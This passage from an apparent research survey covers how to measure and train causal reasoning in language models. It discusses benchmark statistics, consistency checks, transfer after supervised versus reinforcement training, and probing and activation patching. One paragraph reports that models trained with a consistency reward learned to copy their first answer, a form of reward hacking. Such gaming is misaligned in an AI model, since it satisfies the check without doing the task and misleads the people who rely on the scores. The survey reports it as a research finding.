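McNemar's test also assumes that the items are independent. CLadder reuses its stories, and Caliper's gap varied widely from story to story, so 500 questions provide less evidence than 500 unrelated ones would. *evalci* (2026) cites work in which accounting for repeated sampling of the same item more than tripled the standard errors. Tripling the standard error here would reduce the z of 3.7 to 1.2. Researchers who compare many models also need to correct for the number of comparisons, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple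 Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends.

### How the model gives its answer

Scoring the probability of the first word, as Yu and Zhou did for the small models, almost always produces an answer, and repeating the scoring gives the same answer. But *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) notes that first-token probabilities often point to a different answer than the one the model writes.

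Letting a model reason before it answers changes the score from which a drop is measured. On the new CLadder questions of Clarke and colleagues, reasoning raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 76.3% to 91.7% overall, and from 62.2% to 88.9% on deterministic counterfactuals. Its overall accuracy can therefore fall about 26 points before reaching chance (50%) without reasoning, and about 42 points with it. A 12-point drop with reasoning would be larger in points than a 10-point drop without it, but smaller as a share of above-chance accuracy (29% versus 38%).

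Written answers also have to be extracted from the text, and some outputs contain no answer. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of character-level tasks, counts these outputs as wrong but also reports how common they are in each condition. The separate rates matter because missing answers alone could explain a drop in score. In Caliper's chain-of-thought results, Phi-3-mini scored 44.4% with the original names and 33.0% with placeholders, and 35.2% of its outputs over both versions were unusable. If 26% of outputs were unusable with the original names and 45% with placeholders, the model would have been right in 60% of its usable answers both times, and missing answers would account for the whole gap. Excluding unusable outputs doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model may fail to finish the hardest questions.

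Researchers can check whether a length limit causes such a difference by raising it until nearly all answers finish in both versions.

Repeated sampling deals with another kind of noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between repeated answers to the same question

Averaging several answers per question reduces only the variation among a model's answers to the same question, but in most of Wang's comparisons between models, this was the larger source of variation. On a test of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models had to reach about 11 points to be significant with single answers and no pairing, but only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging. Ten answers to each of 500 questions are still less informative than single answers to 5,000 questions.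 Unlike averaging, taking the majority answer raises accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on those it usually gets wrong.

Averages can also hide results on single questions. GPT-5.2 was highly consistent on each of two nearly identical CLadder questions, scoring 100% on one and 8% on the other, but its mean score of 54% looks like guessing.

### Double counterfactual consistency

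All the scores so far require knowing the right answer to every altered question. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a three-step check that doesn't, called double counterfactual consistency.

1. The model answers the original question.
2. It changes something in the question and answers the new version.
3. It makes a second change that undoes the first, and answers again.

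The model is consistent on an item if its first and third answers match. In the revision-course problem, 45% of students would pass if everyone took the course. The model might then change the pass rate for motivated students who take the course from 70% to 90%, which raises the answer to 55%. Restoring the 70% should return the answer to 45%.

But a model can be consistent without reasoning causally. A model that ignored confounding and gave the pass rate among students who chose the course would answer 60%, 76% and 60%, which is also consistent. A model that repeated its first answer at the end would also pass.

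Lin and colleagues tested six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families on general reasoning problems, with a few labelled examples in the prompt to show the format. On school mathematics, most models had higher accuracy than consistency, which the researchers take as a sign of memorised answers. The reverse was generally true on questions about short Python programs, and both scores were low on competition mathematics. A model can also be inconsistent because it solves the original problem properly but then fails to undo its own change, as happened in the inconsistent Phi-4 and Qwen outputs that the researchers examined. The scoring program also compared answers as strings, so it could count equal numbers in different formats as a mismatch.

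They also used the check to choose answers, sampling until the first and third answers agreed, which took 3.97 attempts on average. This substantially improved accuracy on most altered school mathematics problems, had mixed effects on altered programs, and helped little on the original mathematics problems. With Qwen models, the examples in the prompt hurt performance on problems with added irrelevant information, and instructions alone worked better. The comparison methods had only one attempt per question, so some of the gain may come from the extra sampling.

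The model can easily copy its first answer because all three answers are in one output. When the researchers used consistency as a training reward, they had to stop training early to keep the models from learning to repeat the first answer. Running the steps separately and passing on only the previous answer each time would prevent the model from seeing its first answer at the last step, but it would take more compute.

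### What a report should state

For another team to judge a drop, a report needs to give at least:

- the accuracy on each version, the number of items, and the score from always giving the most common answer;
- how many items stayed right, stayed wrong, went from right to wrong and went from wrong to right, and how many changed when the original ran twice;
- the share of unusable answers in each version, and how the scoring treated them;
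- the prompt, the answer format, the reasoning setting, the length limit, and the number of answers sampled per item;
- which items share a story or template, and whether the error estimate allows for it.

Publishing the result for every item, ideally with several answers to each, would let others calculate most of these figures themselves.

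## Testing whether training gives skills that carry over

Researchers can also use altered problems to study what a model learns from training. They train the model on one kind of causal problem, test it on other kinds, and compare its scores with its scores before training.

Researchers can hold out problems that differ from the training set in form, domain or structure. Suppose training raises accuracy by 40 points on new problems of the kind the model practised. If accuracy also rises by about 40 points on the held-out kinds, the model has learned something that doesn't depend on the details of the training set. If it rises by only 5 points, most of the gain was specific to those details, as with the small transformers that learned to rely on the order of mention in forward chains. Researchers also need to run every test on the untrained model, because a held-out set may be harder or easier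 than the practised one.

Most of these experiments compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, usually using a method called GRPO, which makes the model's above-average attempts at each question more likely. Supervised training pushes the model towards the wording of the example solutions as well as their method, so it might transfer less well. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers regardless of their wording or how the model reached them, so it also rewards any shortcut that works on the training problems.

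### Counterfactual questions about programs

In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) built a test from short Python programs with a hidden input. The model has to work backwards from an observed output to infer that input, a step called abduction. They argue that many earlier "counterfactual" tests need no abduction because the question already states every relevant fact. In base-9 arithmetic, for example, the model only has to apply a new rule, which makes the task an intervention.

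The program below is a simplified version of one in the paper. The hidden input r is a whole number from 2 to 8, and "% 10" keeps only the last digit of the result.

```
def f(x, r):
    if r < 5:
        result = x + r
    else:
        result = x * r
    return result % 10
```

The program ran with x = 16 and returned 8. What could it have returned if x had been 18 and r had stayed the same?

1. **Abduction.** With x = 16, the values of r from 2 to 8 give outputs of 8, 9, 0, 0, 6, 2 and 8. The observed output was 8, so r was either 2 or 8.
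2. **Intervention.** Set x to 18 and leave r at 2 or 8.
3. **Prediction.** If r was 2, the result is 20 and the output 0. If r was 8, the result is 144 and the output 4. The answers are 0 and 4.

Each question also has an interventional version that reveals r. Given that r was 8, a model only has to multiply 18 by 8 and answer 4. The main score is exact match, which requires the complete set of answers. A model that gave only 4 in the counterfactual version would score zero on exact match but 67% on F1.

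Vashishtha and colleagues report that strong models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet were 25–40% less accurate on counterfactual questions than on interventional ones. Models without extended reasoning mostly scored below 10% on counterfactual questions about while-loops, but could exceed 70% when given the hidden input r. On word problems with a hidden cost, GPT-4o scored 93.1% when given the cost and 68.6% when it had to infer it.

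Abduction can't explain the whole gap. An interventional question has one answer, while a counterfactual question can have several, and the model must find them all. On short if-else programs, GPT-4o had an F1 of 50.6% but an exact-match score of 25.6%, so its answers were often partly right. The printed test prompts also don't specify which values the hidden inputs can take. In one item with three hidden inputs, at least eight answers are possible if the inputs can be any positive whole numbers, but only two if none exceeds 20. A model that reasons correctly could therefore list answers that aren't in the answer key.

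### Training on if-else programs

The team trained models only on programs with short if-else conditions and held out programs with longer nested conditions, three hidden inputs, or while-loops. It trained the supervised models on worked solutions from a larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and the reinforcement-trained models with GRPO, using exact match as the reward. The table gives exact-match scores in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with two reasoning models for comparison.

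| | Short if-else (in distribution) | Longer if-else | Three hidden inputs | While-loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| Supervised | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |
| The 32B teacher | 69.1 | 77.9 | 47.9 | 63.1 |
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |

Supervised training added 45 points in distribution, but only about 14 on longer conditions and 5 on three hidden inputs, and it slightly lowered the score on while-loops. Reinforcement learning added more in every case, though its gains also shrank, from 54 points in distribution to 30 on longer conditions, 18 on three hidden inputs and 5 on while-loops. Supervised models of all three sizes that Vashishtha and colleagues trained (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) improved on programs with three hidden inputs, so the figures only partly support their claim that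 supervised training fails when the causal structure changes.

The reinforcement gain on while-loops is real but small. The score also rose from 0.8% to 4.2% for the 1.5B model and from 2.7% to 10.5% for the 3B model, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the trained 7B model still failed on 92% of these programs. In one printed item, a loop runs ten times and returns 36, and the model must say what it would have returned after eight passes. Trying whole numbers for r gives 9, which makes the answer 23. This is hard because testing each value means following two running totals through every pass, and one arithmetic slip can spoil the result.

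A high in-distribution score can be a misleading sign that a model's skills will carry over. Supervised training raised the 1.5B model's score on short conditions to 44.4%, compared with only 20.2% for reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement-trained version scored higher on all three held-out kinds of program.

Reinforcement learning on code also raised scores on the word problems at all three sizes, from starting points of 9%, 22% and 39%, while supervised training did not help. The transfer is substantial because both the form and the domain changed. But some of the problems have a shortcut. In the printed example, catering trays cost $68 each, with a 14% discount and an unknown fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88, and the model must find the cost of eleven. It can infer that the fee is 50 cents and calculate $648.78, but it can also get that answer without inferring the fee, by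 multiplying $353.88 by 11/6. This shortcut fails when the hidden cost is a flat fee, so a separate score for flat-fee problems would be stronger evidence of abduction.

To find out what the models had learned, the team had o4-mini grade the models' written solutions for planning and execution. The reinforcement-trained models received the highest planning grades on every set of programs, but their execution grades dropped sharply on while-loops and three hidden inputs. Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that the strategy transferred and that calculation errors now limit the models' performance. But the grading instructions give the lowest planning grade to solutions that start by trying every value of r, which is a valid way to carry out abduction and the easiest one for the small program above. The planning grade therefore partly measures whether a model uses the researchers' preferred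 method.

### Probabilities on ten-variable graphs

The advantage of reinforcement learning was less general in an experiment with explicit causal graphs. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave language models a full description of a causal model with ten two-valued variables, including every arrow and conditional probability. The language models had to calculate the distribution of one variable to within 0.01.

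The team trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of three sizes on 8,000 questions from one level (association, intervention or counterfactual) and tested them on new graphs at all three levels. The main results exclude questions whose rounded answer stays the same if the observation or intervention is ignored. The table shows accuracy in per cent for models trained and tested on the same level, with reinforcement learning first and supervised training second.

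| Level | 3B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 26.3 / 36.0 | 57.4 / 40.4 | 78.0 / 48.0 |
| Intervention | 50.0 / 56.4 | 90.4 / 58.2 | 97.4 / 69.8 |
| Counterfactual | 7.0 / 10.7 | 13.6 / 15.3 | 16.4 / 18.1 |

Reinforcement learning was better only in models with at least 7B parameters, and even then not on counterfactual questions. Questions about interventions were easier than questions about associations because setting a variable only requires calculating its effects, while observing it also requires updating the probabilities of its causes.

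The comparison has a serious confound because the supervised models in the table gave only the final numbers, while the reinforcement-trained models wrote out their reasoning first. Reasoning alone makes a large difference. Before any training, the 32B model scored 89.4% on interventions when it reasoned, more than the 69.8% it reached after supervised training to answer directly.

Lu and colleagues partly separated the two factors in another experiment with the 7B model. They sampled 32 solutions to each training question from the untrained model, kept those with correct answers, and fine-tuned the model on them.

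| 7B model | Intervention | Association | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answer only | 14.3 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Supervised, answer only | 58.2 | 40.4 | 15.3 |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 51.0 | 18.6 | 7.3 |
| Supervised on its own correct reasoning | 75.8 | 40.4 | 10.3 |
| Reinforcement | 90.4 | 57.4 | 13.6 |

Adding written reasoning to supervised training closed just over half of the 32-point gap on interventions, but none of the 17-point gap on associations. The remaining difference may come from the solutions each model practised on. The supervised model learned from a fixed collection containing only solutions that the untrained model could find, which favours easy questions. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps making new attempts as it improves, so it can start learning from questions it used to get wrong. The scores by difficulty fit this explanation. On interventions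 with one or two relevant variables, both models scored above 96%. With five to ten, the reinforcement-trained model scored 58.6% and the supervised model with written reasoning scored 21.6%.

Skills also carried over between levels. Training the 7B model on counterfactual questions, which it barely learned to answer, raised its score on interventions from 51.0% to 86.3%. It had probably become better at the probability calculations that all three levels require. But reinforcement learning did not always produce the higher score. After training on interventions, the reinforcement-trained model scored 39.7% on associations, while the model trained on its own correct solutions scored 42.1%.

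### Why the smallest model and the counterfactuals were exceptions

After reinforcement learning, the 3B model mostly stopped calculating. In a sample of 80 intervention questions, the share of answers that o4-mini judged not to sum over any other variables rose from 36% to 80%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak reasoning before training. A more specific explanation may be that training discouraged reasoning because it lowered the model's chance of a reward. Before training, the model got 27.2% of the full set of intervention questions right when it answered directly and only 22.9% when it reasoned. The 7B model did much better when it reasoned than when it answered directly, even before training.

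The 7B threshold therefore probably does not apply generally. In the program experiments, even the 1.5B model benefited from reinforcement learning, perhaps because directly guessing a complete set of answers rarely succeeds.

The counterfactual result depends on which questions are included. On the 712 of 8,000 test questions that passed the filter, the differences at 7B and 32B were less than two points and could be due to chance. On all 8,000 questions, reinforcement learning led by 66.2% to 51.0% at 7B and by 73.3% to 59.2% at 32B. It also led by 84.9% to 61.1% at 7B on 790 deterministic counterfactuals from CLadder, which Lu and colleagues rewrote in formal notation.

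But a model can answer many of the unfiltered questions correctly while ignoring part of the problem. No trained model reached 20% on the filtered questions. One way to solve these correctly is to use two copies of the graph with the same chance events, one for what happened and one for what would have happened. The researchers found no attempt to do this in the solutions they read, and explaining the method in the prompt did not raise accuracy much. The models had improved at calculation but had not learned the step that distinguishes a counterfactual from an intervention.

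### Five altered versions of one test

Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, compared five training methods, all of which let the model write out its reasoning. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and gave it a little supervised training, called a cold start. They then continued from this version in five ways:

- with more supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions;
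- with DPO or KTO, which learn from a fixed collection of good and bad solutions;
- with PPO or GRPO, which learn from the model's own new attempts.

The training set, CauGym, covers seven causal quantities, including the average treatment effect and the direct and indirect effects. The model must answer yes or no and give the value to four decimal places. The test questions come from CaLM, an existing set. CauGym was built the same way as CaLM, so the unaltered test is close to in-distribution. The team also made five altered versions of the test.

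- In the **rephrased** set, a language model has reworded the whole problem.
- The **omitted** set also leaves out the instruction that names the quantity to calculate.
- The **deconfounding** set contains only problems that require adjusting for a confounder.
- The **redundant** set adds two true but useless facts to each problem.
- The **insufficient** set removes two necessary facts, and the model should say that it can't solve the problem.

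The table gives accuracy in per cent and averages the methods that learn in similar ways.

| Test set | Cold start | Supervised | DPO and KTO | PPO and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51 | 70 | 55 | 93 |
| Rephrased | 47 | 62 | 49 | 86 |
| Omitted | 34 | 40 | 31 | 90 |
| Deconfounding | 39 | 54 | 39 | 84 |
| Redundant | 50 | 66 | 50 | 90 |
| Insufficient | 52 | 54 | 56 | 82 |

The methods differ most clearly on the omitted set, where the instruction is missing. Supervised training raised accuracy over the cold start by 19 points on the original questions but by only 6 on the omitted set, while the gain from PPO and GRPO grew from 42 points to 56. The supervised model had apparently learned to carry out a procedure when the prompt named it, but was much less able to recognise which procedure a question needs.

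On the original questions, GRPO also beat supervised training with four other starting models, including a Llama model (86.1% to 56.0%) and Mistral-7B (51.1% to 41.1%). With Mistral, though, supervised training did better on the redundant set (42.1% to 36.3%). Both methods used 3,500 questions, but the amount of training wasn't equal because GRPO learns from several attempts at each question.

High scores on this test don't always reflect sound reasoning, because the answer key contains at least one clear error. In a printed CauGym example, the probability that "appearance" is high is 43.58% when traffic congestion is low and 5.11% when it is high. The question is whether high appearance would have been more likely if congestion had been high instead of low. The correct answer is "no", but the key gives "yes" because the subtraction was done in the wrong direction.

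The example asks for the effect of treatment on the treated, one of the seven quantities. If this error is common, it would explain why OpenAI's o3 scored 84% on average treatment effects on CaLM but only 30% on effects on the treated, while the GRPO-trained model scored 99% and 90%. Training may have taught the model the key's convention. Dai and colleagues also found faulty questions in CaLM. The headline comparison between the trained 14B model (93.5%) and o3 (55.4%) is therefore weak evidence about their causal reasoning. The comparison between training methods is more reliable, because all of them learned from the same key and GRPO beat supervised training on each of the seven quantities.

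### From nonsense code to medical prose

Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) tested a larger change of domain in *CauSim*. They had language models write causal simulators (structural causal models in Python) by adding one variable at a time, and ran these programs to get the right answers. The variables in the training programs have meaningless names and values. For example, one function returns "XQ" for some inputs and "xq" for others.

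Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered questions about programs with two variables, then four, six and eight. After each stage, the team fine-tuned it on its correct solutions. The team then tested it on predicting the value of every variable in programs with one to ten variables. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after training on nonsense code. The figures for prose are averages over the problem sizes.

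| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense code (in distribution) | 14.7 | 39.2 |
| Medical code | 18.3 | 31.1 |
| Medical prose | 12.3 | 30.9 |
| Three published probability networks | 3.8 | 10.8 |

The gain on medical code was about half the in-distribution gain, although only the subject had changed. The gain on medical prose was larger, at 19 points, but this prose is still close to code and very different from how a doctor would describe the same mechanism. It names each function and its inputs, then states rules such as "if it equals 'partial', return 'primed'".

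Training on nonsense prose instead of code gave only 19.4% on medical prose, and training on code and then prose gave 34.4%. Even when the test was nonsense prose, training on code worked better than training on nonsense prose (27.9% against 25.5%). The untrained model scored about 15% on both nonsense code and nonsense prose, so the difference isn't simply that it started with more correct code solutions to learn from.

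Transfer to problems from other sources was weaker. The three probability networks remained very hard for the trained model. On school mathematics problems that the team converted into causal programs, accuracy rose from 23.1% to 36.4% on counterfactuals, but only from 14.1% to 15.8% on interventions.

Counterfactuals were also easier than interventions for the trained model on nonsense code (43.5% against 34.9%), whereas Vashishtha and colleagues found the opposite. One likely reason is that Astorga and colleagues accept any outcome that fits the observation, while Vashishtha and colleagues require all of them. A counterfactual prompt also includes what happened, so the model has already read the correct values for any variables that the intervention doesn't affect. The size of the gap between interventions and counterfactuals therefore depends heavily on how a test presents and scores its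 questions.

### Training effects found in more than one study

Reinforcement learning usually transferred better than supervised training in three experiments: the one with programs, the one with ten-variable graphs (for models of 7B parameters or more), and CauGym. The supervised models learned from another model's solutions in the first, from bare answers or their own solutions in the second, and from formal solutions rewritten by another model in the third. One poor choice of training text is therefore unlikely to explain the result. But none of the experiments shows that reinforcement learning would still transfer better if both methods used equal computation.

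Several experiments also suggest that models learn more from new attempts than from a fixed set of examples. PPO and GRPO beat DPO and KTO in CauGym, and Lu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly beat training on a fixed set of the model's own solutions. Astorga and colleagues found a similar effect without reinforcement learning. In one version of their training, the model solved problems of every size before any fine-tuning. In the other, it solved each larger size only after learning from the smaller ones. Both versions used the same 64,800 questions, and the second did better. That may only be because it produced more correct solutions to learn from, but this is also a plausible reason why reinforcement learning works.

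Models trained on written reasoning did better than models trained on bare answers on the intervention questions of Lu and colleagues and, by a wide margin, on CausalFlip. On the filtered counterfactuals of Lu and colleagues, models trained only on answers scored higher. Transfer from code to words appeared in both the hidden-cost problems and *CauSim*, although some of the hidden-cost problems allow a shortcut and the prose in *CauSim* resembles code.

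Only one study supports the 7B threshold, and the results with smaller models on programs count against it. All the trained models had at most 32 billion parameters, so these experiments don't show how much the leading models of late 2026 would gain from the same training.

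## Telling a missing skill from an unused one

A model that wrongly answers that the revision course helps may never have worked out the adjusted pass rates. It may also have worked them out but answered from the raw rates, or from the common belief that courses help. The test score is the same either way, but the two failures need different remedies. A model that can't adjust for a confounder has to learn how, while one that can may only need a different prompt. To tell the two apart, researchers look at what the network computes as it produces its answer.

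### What a probe can find

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from these numbers. A researcher could use one to test whether a model works out the adjusted comparison in the revision-course problem.

1. Generate several thousand versions with different numbers, and calculate for each whether the course helps after adjustment.
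2. Run the model on all of them and save the activations h of one layer at the last token of the question.
3. Train the probe on most of the versions. A linear probe has the form ŷ = g(Wh + b), where training sets W and b, and g turns the result into a prediction.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on the remaining versions.

High probe accuracy shows that the activations contain information that predicts the label, but it may not be the information the researcher had in mind. Raw and adjusted comparisons usually agree, so the probe could do well by picking up only the raw one. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the same problem in grammar, where a probe for word classes may just recognise individual words. In the causal case, the researcher has to look at versions where the two comparisons disagree.

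A powerful probe can also do the calculation itself, since the activations must carry the stated pass rates in some form. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, therefore recommend simple probes and a control in which the same kind of probe is trained on random labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus the control's accuracy on the random ones. A failed probe proves less than a successful one because, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, the information may be present in a form that the probe can't detect.

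Even when a well-controlled probe succeeds, that doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes found little there. This limitation is almost an advantage here, because an unused skill should look like a probe finding the right answer inside a model that gives the wrong one.

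### What activation patching can find

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in its activations, by copying them from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre. The two revision-course problems suit it equally well, because they differ only in the direction of one arrow and have opposite answers.

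1. Check that the model answers both versions correctly.
2. Run it on the version where the course helps and save its activations.
3. Run it on the other version, but overwrite the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones.
4. See whether the answer moves from "no" towards "yes", and repeat for other layers and positions.

If the answer changes, the copied activations carry information that the model uses and that differs between the prompts. Here, that information can only be the direction of the arrow or something the model derived from it. The result holds only for prompts like these.

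Copying activations from a correct run into a failing one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the activations being replaced were necessary. If two components can each do the job alone, disabling either one has no effect, so both look unimportant. A state copied from a late layer already contains whatever earlier layers computed from the other prompt, possibly including the finished answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of metric and the way the prompt is corrupted can also change the findings.

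### Vernier and the lexical gap

Yu used both methods in *Vernier* (June 2026) to explain Caliper's lexical gap, the loss of accuracy when placeholders replace variable names. The placeholder question may no longer give the model what it needs. Alternatively, the model may still represent the relevant content but read it out wrongly, which Yu calls representational misalignment. Yu planned to close the gap by training and then examine what had changed.

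The training used 1,500 CLadder questions, each with its original names and with placeholders. It left the model's own weights alone and adjusted a small set of added ones. The quantity to minimise was:

loss = L(original) + L(placeholders) + ½ KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) + ½ KL(p₁ ‖ p₀)

The model has to answer at once, without reasoning, and L penalises wrong answers. p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers in the two versions, and KL measures how far apart two distributions are. The last two terms therefore penalise the model for answering the versions differently. Qwen2.5-7B had the following accuracy, in per cent, on 200 new CLadder questions.

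| Training | Original names | Placeholders | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 54.5 | 8.0 |
| Original questions only | 85.0 | 75.5 | 9.5 |
| Both versions, no penalty for disagreement | 88.5 | 87.5 | 1.0 |
| Vernier | 87.0 | 89.0 | −2.0 |

Practice on both versions closed the gap, and the penalty added little.

Yu then trained a linear probe on the last token's activations to identify which of twelve groups of variable names an original question used, and applied it to the placeholder versions. Vernier training raised the probe's accuracy from 48.0% to 69.5% in Qwen-7B, and from 58.5% to 70.5% in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. The training therefore did not close the gap by removing information about the story from the activations.

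For the patching test, Yu copied the last token's state from the original run into the placeholder run, about 80% of the way through the network. In the untrained Qwen-7B, the patched run gave the same answer as the original run 97% of the time, and accuracy on the placeholder questions rose from 53.5% to 60.5%. Agreement was 99.5% for Qwen-14B and 98% for Llama-3.1-8B. Yu concludes that the information is still present after the names change and that the model reads it out wrongly.

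The tests don't establish this, because the probe identifies the story rather than the answer. Placeholder questions keep words such as "ringing", which may be enough to recognise a story about an alarm clock, but a model can recognise the story without knowing whether the alarm is more likely to ring than not. A probe for the correct answer, applied to the untrained model's activations on placeholder questions, would have tested the claim directly.

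The patch can't show what the model had worked out from the placeholders, because it imports a state computed from the original question. Yu's control suggests that this state mostly carried a finished "yes" or "no". When the state came from an unrelated question that the model had answered the same way, agreement was 96.5%, practically as high as with the matching question. Copying the state at the last layer should reproduce the original answer every time, since only the output step follows, but agreement in Qwen-7B was just 63.5%. This points to a technical fault in at least this part of the experiment.

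The models also had little skill to read out before training. On 1,000 new CLadder questions, four untrained models scored between 53% and 57% with the original names, and their gaps of 1.0 to 2.2 points could all be due to chance. In a similar test, Vernier raised Qwen-7B's accuracy on the original questions from 55.8% to 84.2%. A repair that only made the model treat placeholders like names would not have changed that score. The model had evidently learned how to answer CLadder questions, perhaps through the patterns in the numbers that let Clarke and colleagues' random forest score 87%.

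The best evidence for something more general is CRASS, which wasn't in the training. On its 274 questions the gap fell from 35.0 to 23.7 points in Qwen-7B and from 27.4 to 16.8 in Qwen-14B. Elsewhere the method failed or had mixed results:

- **Phi-3-mini** closed its CLadder gap mainly by getting worse on the original questions. Its CRASS gap hardly moved.
- **Qwen2.5-1.5B** still had a gap of 3.5 points after training, and the probe became less accurate.
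- **Gemma-2-2B** closed the gap, but its intermediate layers disagreed more about the answers to the two versions than before.
- **Mistral-7B** reached at least 98% on both versions, but its score on school mathematics collapsed from 52.5% to 16.0%. Gentler training avoided most of that damage and left its CLadder accuracy at about 60%.
- **e-CARE** improved little. On 1,000 questions the gap fell by 2.0 points in Qwen-7B and 0.8 in Qwen-14B. In Qwen-32B, on a smaller sample, it grew by 2.5.

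### When observations compete with interventions

A better way to show that a skill is present but unused is to change only the prompt, not the weights. Xun (2026) did this in *Evidence-Type Competition* with small transformers of about 26 million parameters, trained from scratch on artificial causal models called "worlds". In each of the 50 test worlds, a hidden confounder makes X and Y negatively correlated, even though raising X increases Y. This is like the revision-course problem with the signs reversed.

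A prompt contains a few records from one world and a question about what Y would be if someone set X to a given number. Observational records list the values of all variables when nobody interferes, and intervention records list them after someone has set X. Xun asked for Y at five settings of X and fitted a line through the answers. A world counts as right if the line's slope is above 0.05, reversed if it is below −0.05, and flat otherwise. Because four random records can mislead even a perfect reader, Xun averaged the predictions over eight sets of records. This reduced how often a perfect reader would get the direction wrong from 26% to 9%.

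The table compares three models. Every training question was about an intervention, but the records in the prompt differed. The last column shows the model's slope divided by the true slope.

| Records in training and test prompts | Right | Flat | Reversed | Average relative slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 | −0.29 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 | −0.09 |
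| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 | 0.42 |

The scores of 41 and 18 out of 50 come from two separately trained models, each tested on the kind of prompt it was trained on. The model trained on mixed records might never have acquired the skill, so the scores don't show that it had the skill and failed to use it.

The evidence that the mixed model had an unused skill comes from changing its prompts after training. When Xun removed the observational records, the model got 7 of 9 worlds right, and its average relative slope rose to 0.56, about the same as the interventions-only model's on those worlds. Nine worlds is a small sample, but the pattern was similar in a larger test of 37 worlds. The mixed model was right in 31 of them with four intervention records and one observational record, in 22 with two observational records, and in 17 with four. Replacing the observed values with zeros also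 helped, so the extra length of the prompt wasn't the main problem.

It is less clear what the mixed model had learned, because X increased Y in every training and test world. A model that always predicted an increase would have scored 50 out of 50. Xun found a bias toward predicting increases when testing the models on worlds built from CLadder's causal models, where effects can be positive or negative. Among 27 worlds with a negative effect, the mixed model predicted an increase in 25 and the interventions-only model in 24. Removing the observations may therefore have restored a tendency to answer "up" along with whatever ability the model had to read the intervention records.

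Xun retrained both models with positive and negative effects, so "up" was no longer a safe answer. On familiar kinds of worlds, the interventions-only model reached a relative slope of 0.74, so it could learn to infer an effect's direction from the evidence. The mixed model, trained on both interventions and observations, stayed near zero (−0.06) and showed no sign of this skill. Removing the observations from its prompts would show whether it had learned the skill but wasn't using it.

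Xun also patched activations from runs with zeros into runs with real observations. Patching the positions of the observational records restored the whole effect in the early layers and none of it in the last. Both results are close to inevitable, because an early patch nearly amounts to replacing the records themselves, and the model no longer uses those positions after the last layer. The second-to-last layer is more informative, because the records still had most of their influence there. Xun found no small group of components responsible for this influence.

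### Predicting errors from internal variables

If researchers know which intermediate result a model needs, they can check for it on a new question before trusting the answer. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether such checks predict mistakes on out-of-distribution questions, mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. None of their five tasks tests causal reasoning, and "causal" in the title refers to causes inside the network.

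- **Indirect object identification** asks for the missing name in sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to".
- **PriceTag** asks whether a price lies between two bounds.
- **RAVEL** tests factual recall.
- **MMLU** consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.
- **UnlearnHP** tests whether the model follows an instruction.

For each task, the team took a description of the necessary steps from earlier research. In PriceTag, for example, the model has to compare the price with each bound and combine the two results. The team then searched for the part of the activations that holds such an intermediate result. They looked for directions that, when copied from one prompt to another, change the answer as the description predicts.

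Their first prediction method, counterfactual simulation, copies the intermediate result from a new question into several questions the model is known to answer correctly. If the copied value consistently produces the expected answers, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new question is right. The other method, value probing, trains a classifier to recognise the possible values of the intermediate result. It predicts an error when the new question's activations don't clearly match any of them.

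The comparison methods were the model's confidence (the probability it gives to its own words) and probes trained to recognise right and wrong answers. The team scored every method by AUC-ROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows four of the ten shifts, with the best confidence score for each.

| Shift | Confidence | Probe at the last token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
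|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Missing name, other language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, added distractor | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |

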